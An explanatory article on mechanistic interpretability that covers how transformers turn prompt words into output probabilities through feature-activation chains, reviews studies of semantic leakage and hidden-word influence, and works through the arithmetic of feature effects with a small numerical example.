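# How input words activate features that change what a language model says

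## From input words to output probabilities: the parts of the model involved

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the model computes those probabilities from the text. Many of its researchers describe part of a model's internal activity in terms of features, which are units that respond to particular inputs and make particular outputs more likely. Sometimes an input word activates one feature, that feature activates others, and the last of them raise the probability of certain words or topics. This sequence, called a feature-activation chain, is one explanation of how a word in a prompt changes what the model writes.

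### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" illustrates how the parts of a transformer fit together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, and the model continued with "Austin".

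The text is first split into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. Tokens do not always match spelling. For example, the small Anthropic model examined in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) represents capitals as a "Caps Lock" token followed by lower-case letters. The model looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary.

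From then on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. It is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. The survey by Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, gives the update at each layer, which in words is:

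new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, here the one for "is". At first, that vector contains no information about Dallas or capitals. Attention layers bring this information over from earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from all these positions to the residual stream at the current position.

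An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector it reads and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the result and adds the product to the residual stream. For example, attention can carry information about Dallas to the position of "is", and an MLP layer can turn information about Dallas into information about Texas.

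After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by a matrix called the unembedding. This yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The total is always 100%, so one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls. After "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model that Ameisen and colleagues studied gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, which left 35% for all other tokens.

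Some of a word's influence on the output bypasses the model's layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that an embedding also flows directly through the residual stream to the unembedding, and that this path helps the model learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The direct path isn't enough for the Dallas prompt, because "Austin" depends on a combination of several words, none of which is the last word of the prompt.

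### Neurons as detectors of text

The idea that units inside a network have functions people can describe came to language-model research from image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1. They proposed, in what they called speculative claims, that its basic units are features, which correspond to directions in the space of neuron activity, and that weights connect features into "circuits" that carry out recognisable steps. For example, one circuit combines detectors for wheels and windows into a car detector.

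Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave a similar account of MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each neuron's input weights as a key, which detects a pattern in the text, and its output weights as a value, which favours certain next words. To test whether keys detect patterns, they took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Most patterns in the lower layers were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to fragments ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers had more to do with meaning, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

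The evidence linking values to the next word was weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value promoted most strongly matched the actual next word of the fragment that most activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases. A random guess would match 0.0004% of the time, so the connection is real, but for most neurons the two words differed. In the lower layers, they almost never matched. The clearest individual cases look like very short chains from input to output. One neuron most strongly promoted the word "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 fragments that activated it most, including one about bees and wasps that resemble each other.

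*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examined the 30 words that each value promoted most, rather than only the top one. These words were often related. One list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the 16-layer model, annotators could assign 55% of the top words to some concept, compared with 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 37% and 16%. On this account, a neuron pushes the output towards a subject more often than towards a single word.

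### Why many researchers look past single neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, later found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make chains of neurons hard to interpret. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relations.

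A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could happen. A space with many dimensions can hold far more directions that are almost at right angles to each other than directions that are exactly at right angles. If each concept gets one of these almost perpendicular directions, an active concept makes the others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts, because few are then active together.

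"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. One network was trained to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them, despite the interference this caused. The paper leaves open how far the result applies to real networks.

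Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the average prediction error (as measured in language model training) is about 0.8. If it responds to two unrelated kinds, the error falls to about 0.7, so training will favour the ambiguous neuron. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition real language models contain and whether learned features improve on neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many learned features as "neurons in disguise".

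### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts lie along directions that span multiple neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that does this for one place in the model. It takes the vector of activity there, converts it into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list as closely as it can. Each entry in the list is a feature. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a version with 4,096 features. The features show what is active at that point in the model, but not how the next layer transforms it.

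A transcoder, by contrast, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the advantage with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that this feature, located before an MLP layer, helps to activate another feature after it. If the features come from sparse autoencoders, the experiment doesn't show whether the link holds on other prompts, because the link runs through thousands of neurons whose response changes with the input. With transcoders, the direct link between two features at the same position is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a number that is the same for every prompt.

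A basic transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Both kinds are approximations, so a chain found in the substitute may not exist in the original model.

### What counts as a feature, and three kinds of it

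Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Rai and colleagues describe it as a property of the input that people can interpret and that the model encodes in its activity. For example, the token "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". This definition covers only what activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, offer a more useful definition for studying chains, treating a feature as a pair of directions. The feature reads along the first direction, becoming more active the further the residual stream points that way, once past a threshold. It writes along the second, adding that direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. What activates a feature and what it promotes therefore need separate evidence.

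Ameisen and colleagues distinguish input features from output features. Input features activate on particular tokens or groups of similar tokens and are common in early layers. The features for the word "Dallas" in the Dallas prompt are an example. Output features promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. Researchers label them by what they promote, such as "say Austin". Many features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. The Texas features, for example, are active on a prompt that never mentions Texas, and they help produce an answer other than "Texas".

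Liu and Deng checked this arrangement against the weights of several models. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, features that respond to a coherent group of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features that promote a coherent group of output tokens were almost absent at the start and made up more than half of all features in the final layer. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, however, features that align with output tokens were common at both ends of the network and rarer in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which makes the two roles harder to distinguish. The order from input to abstract to output features is a tendency whose strength depends on the model.

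They also tested whether the features that appeared to promote certain words really did so, by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the change in the logit of the word most closely associated with it. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than when they switched off a feature of similar size with no clear associated word.

### What a claim about a chain asserts

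A claim about a feature-activation chain has four parts: a trigger, one or more links, an effect on the output, and the assertion that every link is causal. For example, the trigger might be the token "Dallas". The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which, together with features for "capital", activate "say Austin" and raise the probability of "Austin". If every link is causal, weakening the "Dallas" features would weaken the "Texas" features and, through them, make "Austin" less likely.

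Causation is the hardest part to establish, because two features may be active on the same prompts when an earlier feature drives both. Suppressing either one would then leave the other unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to map the contributions of features on a single prompt. They therefore treat these graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features inside the original model.

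A claim of this kind can be true but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found that the route through Texas coexists with a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the chain is one of several causes of the answer. A chain found on one prompt also may not hold on another. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. For most features, the direction of the effect on the output varied with the surrounding text.

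## Behavioural experiments: irrelevant prompt words that change the subject of the output

If features carry a prompt word's influence to the output, a word may sometimes affect unrelated text. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) named this effect semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. Researchers can test for it without looking inside the model, by changing one part of the prompt and comparing the outputs.

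### Measuring leakage with paired prompts

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts, each containing a concept that should not affect the answer, and matched each with a control prompt without the concept. One test prompt is "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and its control is "His favorite food is". GPT-4o answered the koala prompt with "eucalyptus leaves". Some controls keep the opening sentence and remove only the concept, so a field trip to the zoo becomes a field trip.

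Their measure, the Leak-Rate, depends on which of the two outputs is closer in meaning to the concept. An embedding model, which gives texts with related meanings similar vectors, supplies the similarity scores. Each pair of outputs then gets one of three values:

- 1 if the test output is closer to the concept
- 0 if the control output is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average of these values, written as a percentage. If the concept has no effect, either output is equally likely to be the closer one, so the expected value is 50%.

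Three of the 13 models were from OpenAI, and ten were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their Leak-Rates ranged from 61% to 86% across three similarity measures. GPT-4o scored 77%, 70% and 85%, so a Leak-Rate is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. Llama models with extra training to follow instructions mostly leaked more than the versions without it. Llama models also leaked most at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token, so the leaked word is often the model's top choice rather than a result of random sampling.

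Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which output was more related to the concept, as a check on the automatic scores. For the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. The effect therefore also appears in human judgements, though the automatic figures may be somewhat high.

Leakage also appeared outside short English completions. Gonen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, and also made mixed prompts that began in Chinese or Hebrew and ended in English. Judged by people, GPT-4o's outputs had Leak-Rates of 71% to 78% across these four settings. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o wrote about a coastal town, a basket for seashells and playful dolphins. Across 23 such names, the Leak-Rate was between 61% and 79%, depending on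 the similarity measure.

Some of these outputs may not be mistakes, since a human writer might also give a child named Coral a home by the sea. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection to the prompt word than natural text would have. However, the Leak-Rate compares a model only with itself, and they did not ask people to complete the same prompts. Their results therefore show that the concept changed the output, but not that the change was excessive.

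### One prompt pair, sampled many times

The yellow prompt shows how the measurement works in practice. The test prompt is "He likes yellow. He works as a" and the control is "He works as a". Gonen and colleagues sampled up to ten outputs at each of four temperatures, which gives 40 pairs of outputs. Suppose one pair consists of "school bus driver" and "software engineer", and their similarities to "yellow" are 0.42 and 0.18. This pair gets a 1. If the test output is closer in 27 pairs, the control output is closer in 7, and 6 are tied, the Leak-Rate for this prompt is:

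(27 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 40 = 75%

This figure measures how often the shift occurs but not how large it is, because a difference of 0.01 in similarity counts as much as a difference of 0.24. It also covers only one concept, however many samples the researcher draws, so the average over many different prompts matters more than the result for any single one. A further prompt, such as "He likes blue. He works as a", would help to show whether the word "yellow" is responsible or whether any opening sentence would have changed the answer.

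A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can measure the shift directly. Suppose the word "yellow" raises the probability that the next token is "school" from 0.2% to 4%. The odds of "school" (its probability divided by the combined probability of all other tokens) rise from about 0.002 to 0.042, a factor of about 21. The log-odds shift is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 3.0. It is more closely connected to feature chains than the Leak-Rate is, because features act on the scores that determine these probabilities.

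### Leakage from a concept that belongs to someone else

One possible explanation of leakage is that the model builds a profile of the person in the prompt. Someone who likes yellow might, after all, enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by giving the concept to a different person. They put 246 concept prompts into three forms, which made 738 prompts in all:

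- the same person, referred to by a pronoun: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- the same person, referred to by name: "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- two different people: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

All nine models tested had Leak-Rates above 50% even when the prompt named two different people, and four leaked more than when the person was the same. A profile of Michael can't explain this, because the prompt says nothing about him. The presence of the word is enough to cause leakage, although profile-building could add to the effect in other prompts.

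Chen and colleagues then applied the same idea to gender stereotypes. They gave models sentences in which a person only came across something, such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", and asked for the person's likely gender. Concepts stereotypically associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14% to 35%. Across both male and female concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person took part in the activity, for example by shopping at the store.

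They also measured the log-odds of a female rather than a male word directly after the opening sentence, in four models without instruction tuning. The average shift towards the stereotype was 0.81 when the person engaged with the concept (multiplying the odds by about 2.2) and 0.66 when the concept was only nearby (about 1.9). The models had not yet written anything, so the prompt alone had changed the probabilities.

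### Words the model was told to hide

A stricter test is whether a model can keep a word from influencing its writing when told to. In Holtzman and West (2026), *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a model received a secret word, such as "violin", and instructions not to mention or hint at it, then wrote a short story on any subject. A second copy of the model read two stories written with different secret words and guessed which one went with a given word. Chance accuracy was 50%.

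Although the secret word never appeared in a story, the guesser was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the secret word "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Opus identified the secret words behind DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend on a model recognising its own habits.

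The 420 trials per model are weaker evidence than they appear. They come from every possible pairing of just 15 stories, so one revealing story can affect many trials. Two further sets of 15 words gave the same general result, but randomly chosen common nouns lowered accuracy to between 60% and 70% for the same four models. Accuracy on GPT-5.4's stories was 42%, significantly below chance. Holtzman and West think these stories contain a signal that the guesser misreads, but two other models that read the stories scored only 43% and 50%.

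Three variations show what the effect depends on:

- **A stronger instruction to hide the word.** When told to avoid every theme associated with the word, most models wrote about conspicuously different things. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. Accuracy fell well below 50% for six of the seven models tested, so the word still affected the stories, in the opposite direction.
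- **Less room for choice.** Short jokes revealed nothing, with accuracy between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.
- **A decoy.** Holtzman and West told the models to focus on a second word instead. For Llama 4, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy became detectable at 71%.

A general instruction to ignore irrelevant text doesn't reliably help either. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, put emotional sentences before unrelated ones, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". They counted how often the output moved towards the emotion of the first sentence, where 50% again means no effect. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the instruction lowered the rate from 65% to 60% on one set of prompts and raised it from 66% to 70% on another.

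### Whether larger models leak more

The evidence on model size is mixed. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the original 109 prompts on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table compares her results with those of the other studies. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Study | Models, from small to large | Measure | Result |
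|---|---|---|---|
| Smilga | Qwen2.5 Instruct: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | Leak-Rate (BERTScore) | 69%, 75%, 83%, 75% |
| Smilga | The same models | Leak-Rate (SentenceBERT) | 78%, 79%, 74%, 81% |
| Gonen and colleagues | Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B | Leak-Rate (BERTScore) | 67%, 70%, 72% |
| Köprü and colleagues | Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B | Leak-Rate (SentenceBERT) | 83%, 82%, 69% |
| Holtzman and West | Gemma 3: 4B, 12B, 27B | Secret word identified | 59%, then 83% to 84% for both larger models |

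The 3B model in Smilga's study leaked most on one similarity measure and least on the other. She attributes its high score mainly to repeating the prompt's words, as when a cake with "tangerine orange" icing got "tangerine orange" candles. Such repetition counts as leakage but can occur without any association between concepts.

Smilga also suggests that very small models might leak less because they make little use of the earlier text. Her smallest model continued a sentence about a painted house by adding a tree in the yard, whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. This could also explain the secret-word results, where Llama models with 3B and 8B parameters showed no detectable leakage and one with 70B reached 84%. Writing a story around a hidden word requires the model to keep using the word over many paragraphs, whereas the Leak-Rate prompts need only a few more words.

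Larger models therefore seem to leak more in long, open-ended writing, but short completions show no consistent trend. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the results don't show how much the strongest current models leak.

### From an effect to a mechanism

These experiments show whether a concept in the prompt causes a change in the output, because the researcher changes only that concept and compares many samples. They can also measure the size of the effect and find the conditions under which it grows or disappears. They can't identify the path inside the model, because different paths can produce the same outputs.

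With the koala prompt, features for "koala" might activate features for "eucalyptus", which then make a group of related words more likely. Alternatively, an attention head might copy information about koalas to the last position, where it raises the score of "eucalyptus" without any feature in between. Both mechanisms would produce the same answer and the same Leak-Rate. Longer texts are also harder to interpret because words the model has already written affect what it writes next. Once a story about Coral mentions a coastal town, the town itself makes seashells and dolphins more likely, so the name may have directly influenced only the choice of town.

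In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher logit to any token that appeared earlier in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 36 of the 1,024 attention heads as responsible for the effect on questions about capital cities. With all heads active, a distracting city name from the prompt ranked about 38th on average among possible next tokens. With the 36 heads switched off, it ranked about 1,290th, not far from its rank of about 1,757th when the prompt contained no distraction.

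Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different kinds of question, but Zheng and Shi (2026, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*) report that many of the heads are shared between kinds. Liu and Chu (2026, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*) found a similar effect for whole sentences, and the effect weakened as models grew. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025, *Don't Think of the White Bear*) found that forbidding a word in the prompt can make the model more likely to say it, and traced most of the increase to 15 to 20 heads. All four studies are about models repeating words or sentences from the prompt, so they could explain why a model repeats "yellow" but not why "yellow" leads it to say "school bus".

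Two other studies look more directly at associations between meanings. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention certain concepts. Simple classifiers could still detect a forbidden concept in the model's internal activity, and the outputs were slightly closer in meaning to that concept (by 0.012 on the similarity scale) than outputs from prompts without it. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and did not test whether the internal activity caused the shift.

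Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, intervened inside models, using 245 idioms such as "kick the bucket". When they disabled parts of the early layers at the idiom, completions that fit the figurative meaning became less likely and literal ones more likely. They found that the literal meaning also has its own route to the output, alongside the figurative one. This route might explain one of Gonen and colleagues' examples, in which a woman gets "cold feet" before speaking and GPT-4o writes that she hurt her ankle the next day, but Oh and colleagues did not test for leakage.

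No known study has traced semantic leakage from an irrelevant word through features to the output, so the link between leakage and feature chains is an untested inference. A direct test would be to find features that respond to "yellow", check whether they activate features for school buses, and switch the school-bus features off. If the chain causes the effect, the model should answer "school bus driver" less often after the yellow prompt, while its answers to the control prompt should barely change.

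## The arithmetic of a chain: how an active feature changes a word's probability

To test whether "yellow" leads to "school bus" through features, a researcher needs to know how strongly each feature should affect the next one and the output. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition. The invented example below shows all of it, using vectors of three numbers instead of the hundreds or thousands in real models.

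The prompt is again "He likes yellow. He works as a". Suppose attention has already carried some information about "yellow" to the last position, where the residual stream is (1, 0.5, 0). The example follows a "colour" feature at this position and its effect on the word "painter".

### How a feature becomes active

A feature's activation depends on the dot product of its read direction and the residual stream. To get a dot product, multiply the first numbers of the two vectors, then the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. The rule is:

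activation = read direction · residual stream, if this exceeds the threshold; otherwise 0

The colour feature has the read direction (2, 0, 0) and a threshold of 1. The dot product is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the activation is 2.

Ameisen and colleagues use this rule, called JumpReLU, in their cross-layer transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders instead add a learned constant to the dot product and replace negative results with zero. With a constant of −1, the colour feature's activation would be 1 rather than 2, so an activation of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in every transcoder.

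The same dot product can show which words trigger a feature directly. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's read direction with every vocabulary token's embedding and rank the tokens by the result. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The ranking identifies this as a feature for mostly Polish surnames, without running the model on any text. But it covers only the direct route from the embedding, so it misses triggers that reach the feature through other layers.

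### From an activation to a word's logit

An active feature adds a multiple of its write direction to the residual stream:

written vector = activation × write direction

The colour feature's write direction is (0, 0.5, 1). It therefore adds (0, 1, 2), and the stream changes from (1, 0.5, 0) to (1, 1.5, 2).

A word's logit is the dot product of the final vector and the word's own vector in the unembedding. The dot product with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so it is possible to calculate one feature's share of the logit:

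direct effect on a logit = activation × (write direction · word vector)

If the vector for "painter" is (0, 0, 1), the colour feature raises its logit by 2 × 1 = 2. Geva and colleagues call the part in brackets a static score because it depends only on the model's weights. They call the activation a dynamic coefficient because it depends on the prompt. A researcher can therefore list the words whose logits a feature raises without choosing a prompt, but needs a prompt to calculate the size of the increase.

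This formula leaves out normalisation. Before the unembedding, most models divide the final vector by a measure of its size. For (1, 1.5, 2), a common version of this step (RMSNorm) divides by about 1.55, which would reduce the effect on "painter" from 2 to about 1.3. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so contributions would no longer simply add up. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) solves this by fixing the divisor at its value in the unmodified run. The rest of the example ignores normalisation.

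### From a logit to a probability

Because softmax is exponential, adding 2 to one logit multiplies that word's odds by e², or about 7.4, if the other logits stay the same. If "painter" starts with a probability of 5%, its odds rise from 0.053 to 0.389, which is a probability of 28%.

The change in probability depends heavily on the starting probability. The same 2-logit increase raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 50% to 88%. A feature can therefore change a word's logit by the same amount in two prompts but noticeably change the text in only one of them.

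Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so if a feature raised every word's logit by 2, the probabilities would stay the same. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit before they measure an effect, and so do Rushing and Nanda (2024) in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

A word can also become less likely without any feature lowering its score. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten neurons with the largest output in each layer of a GPT-2 model. When a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, these neurons added 1.3 to its score on average. When a layer moved the top-ranked word down, they still added 0.1 to that word's score. The word fell mostly because other words' scores rose more.

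A feature that makes words about a whole subject more likely can have a large combined effect even if each word's probability rises only slightly. Suppose ten words about painting have a probability of 1% each, and the colour feature raises all their logits by 1. Each word's probability rises only to 2.3%, but their combined probability rises from 10% to about 23%.

### From one feature to the next

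A later feature reads from the same residual stream, so the calculation for features resembles the one for words, with a read direction in place of the word vector:

effect on a later feature's sum = activation × (write direction · read direction)

The "sum" here is the later feature's dot product with the stream, before the threshold is applied. Suppose a "school bus" feature in a later layer has the read direction (0, 2, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. The colour feature adds 2 × (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 4 to its sum, and the original stream, (1, 0.5, 0), adds 1, for a total of 5. If an "office" feature is also active and contributes −4, the total falls to 1, which is below the threshold, so the school-bus feature stays inactive.

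| Active features | School-bus feature's sum | Its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Office | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
| Colour and office | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 | 0 |

The colour feature always adds 4 to the sum, but because of the threshold, its effect on the activation depends on what else is in the sum. Without the office feature, it raises the activation from 0 to 5, more than the 4 it added. With the office feature, it doesn't change the activation.

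The threshold also explains how several weak triggers can together activate a feature that none could activate alone. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.5 and three words in a prompt each add 0.6 to its sum. Two of the words add only 1.2, which leaves the feature inactive, but all three add 1.8 and activate it. Removing any one of them would deactivate the feature, so in an experiment that removes one word at a time, each word would appear responsible for the entire activation. For the same reason, a word that has no effect in one prompt may have a large effect in another.

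A strongly active feature may have no effect on the output. Its write direction may be at right angles to the vectors of all the likely words and to the read directions of later features. It may push later features towards their thresholds without getting any of them across, or other features may cancel what it writes. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every active feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. A feature's activation predicted this change less well than its direct effect on the logits did. The best predictor also counted the feature's influence through other features.

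In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature has a separate write direction for each layer it writes to, and the calculation uses the sum of the directions that the later feature can read. Two features can be strongly connected in the weights even if they are never active together, a problem known as interference.

### How attention carries a feature's effect to another position

The example began with information about "yellow" already at the last position. An attention head could have brought it there. Besides weighting the earlier positions, a head applies a value matrix and an output matrix, which determine what it takes from them and how it writes this at the new position. Multiplying the two matrices together gives a single one, the value-output matrix. For a feature at an earlier position, the effect is:

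effect through a head = attention weight × activation × (transformed write direction · read direction)

Suppose an input feature for the word "yellow" has an activation of 2 and the write direction (0, 0, 1), so it writes (0, 0, 2) at the position of "yellow". The head's value-output matrix moves the third number of a vector into first place and sets the others to zero, which gives (2, 0, 0). If the attention weight is 0.5, the head adds (1, 0, 0) at the last position. The 1 in (1, 0.5, 0) comes from this addition, and it gives the colour feature its sum of 2.

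Without the head, the two features would not be connected, because the dot product of (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0) is zero. Comparing the write and read directions of features at different positions can therefore miss a real link, or suggest a false one, unless the calculation includes the head between them.

Dunefsky and colleagues do the calculation in reverse, starting from the later feature. They use the head's matrix to translate that feature's read direction into the direction it effectively reads at the earlier position. In the example, (2, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 2), and multiplying by the attention weight gives (0, 0, 1). The dot product with the written vector, (0, 0, 2), is again 2. They can then repeat the step to follow a chain backwards through several heads and features. The method for tracing a whole prompt adds up the contributions of all such routes between two features.

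The example now contains a complete chain from "yellow" to "painter", but the colour feature's threshold of 1 makes the chain fragile. If the yellow feature's activation fell from 2 to 0.9, the colour feature's sum would also fall to 0.9, which is below the threshold. "Painter" would then lose the full 2 logits it gets from the chain, even though the yellow feature was still active.

These calculations treat the attention weights as fixed, a practice that Dunefsky and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues. But features can also change these weights. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, went further and fixed the attention weights, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of the MLP layers at their values for one prompt. The whole model then reduced to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results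 reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. However, even a slightly different prompt needed new matrices. Multiplication and addition can therefore account for the model's output on one prompt, but they don't explain how the fixed values arose or how other words would change them.

### Why some chains need intermediate features

Some patterns are impossible to detect with a single sum and threshold, however the weights are set. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that should respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. The feature receives one contribution from the first number and one from the second. Whatever those contributions are, the following totals must be equal:

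sum for "1 + 4" plus sum for "2 + 3" = sum for "1 + 3" plus sum for "2 + 4"

Both sides add the same four contributions in a different order. If the feature is active on "1 + 4" and "2 + 3", both sums on the left exceed its threshold. At least one sum on the right must also exceed it, because otherwise the right side would be smaller than the left. So the feature must also respond to "1 + 3" or "2 + 4", neither of which adds up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

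For example, suppose the threshold is 1.5. A 2 as the first number contributes 2, a 4 as the second number contributes 2, and other numbers contribute nothing. The feature is correctly active on "1 + 4" and "2 + 3", where the contributions total 2, and correctly inactive on "1 + 3". But on "2 + 4" they total 4, so the feature is most active on a pair where it should be inactive.

Adding a step with intermediate features solves the problem. One intermediate feature can receive an input of 1 when the first number is 1 and another input of 1 when the second number is 4. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both numbers are present. Another intermediate feature can do the same for 2 and 3. The "sum is 5" feature then needs input from only one of them. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and call them lookup table features. One of them responds to a number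 ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and helps activate features for sums ending in 5.

A feature can still detect a simple combination under this constraint. A "say Austin" feature, for example, can receive contributions from "Texas" and "capital" and stay inactive unless both are present. But a feature has difficulty matching pairs. If it responded to "Paris" with "France" and to "Rome" with "Italy", it would also have to respond to "Paris" with "Italy" or "Rome" with "France". This argument assumes that the two words contribute separately, so it doesn't apply if one word changes how much attention the other receives.

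### Direct and total effects

The colour feature's direct effect on "painter" is 2 logits, but the feature may also affect the output by changing later features. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the direct effect, which goes straight to the output, from the indirect effect, which passes through later parts of the model. Their third quantity, the total effect, is the change in the output when a researcher alters the feature and lets everything after it change as a result.

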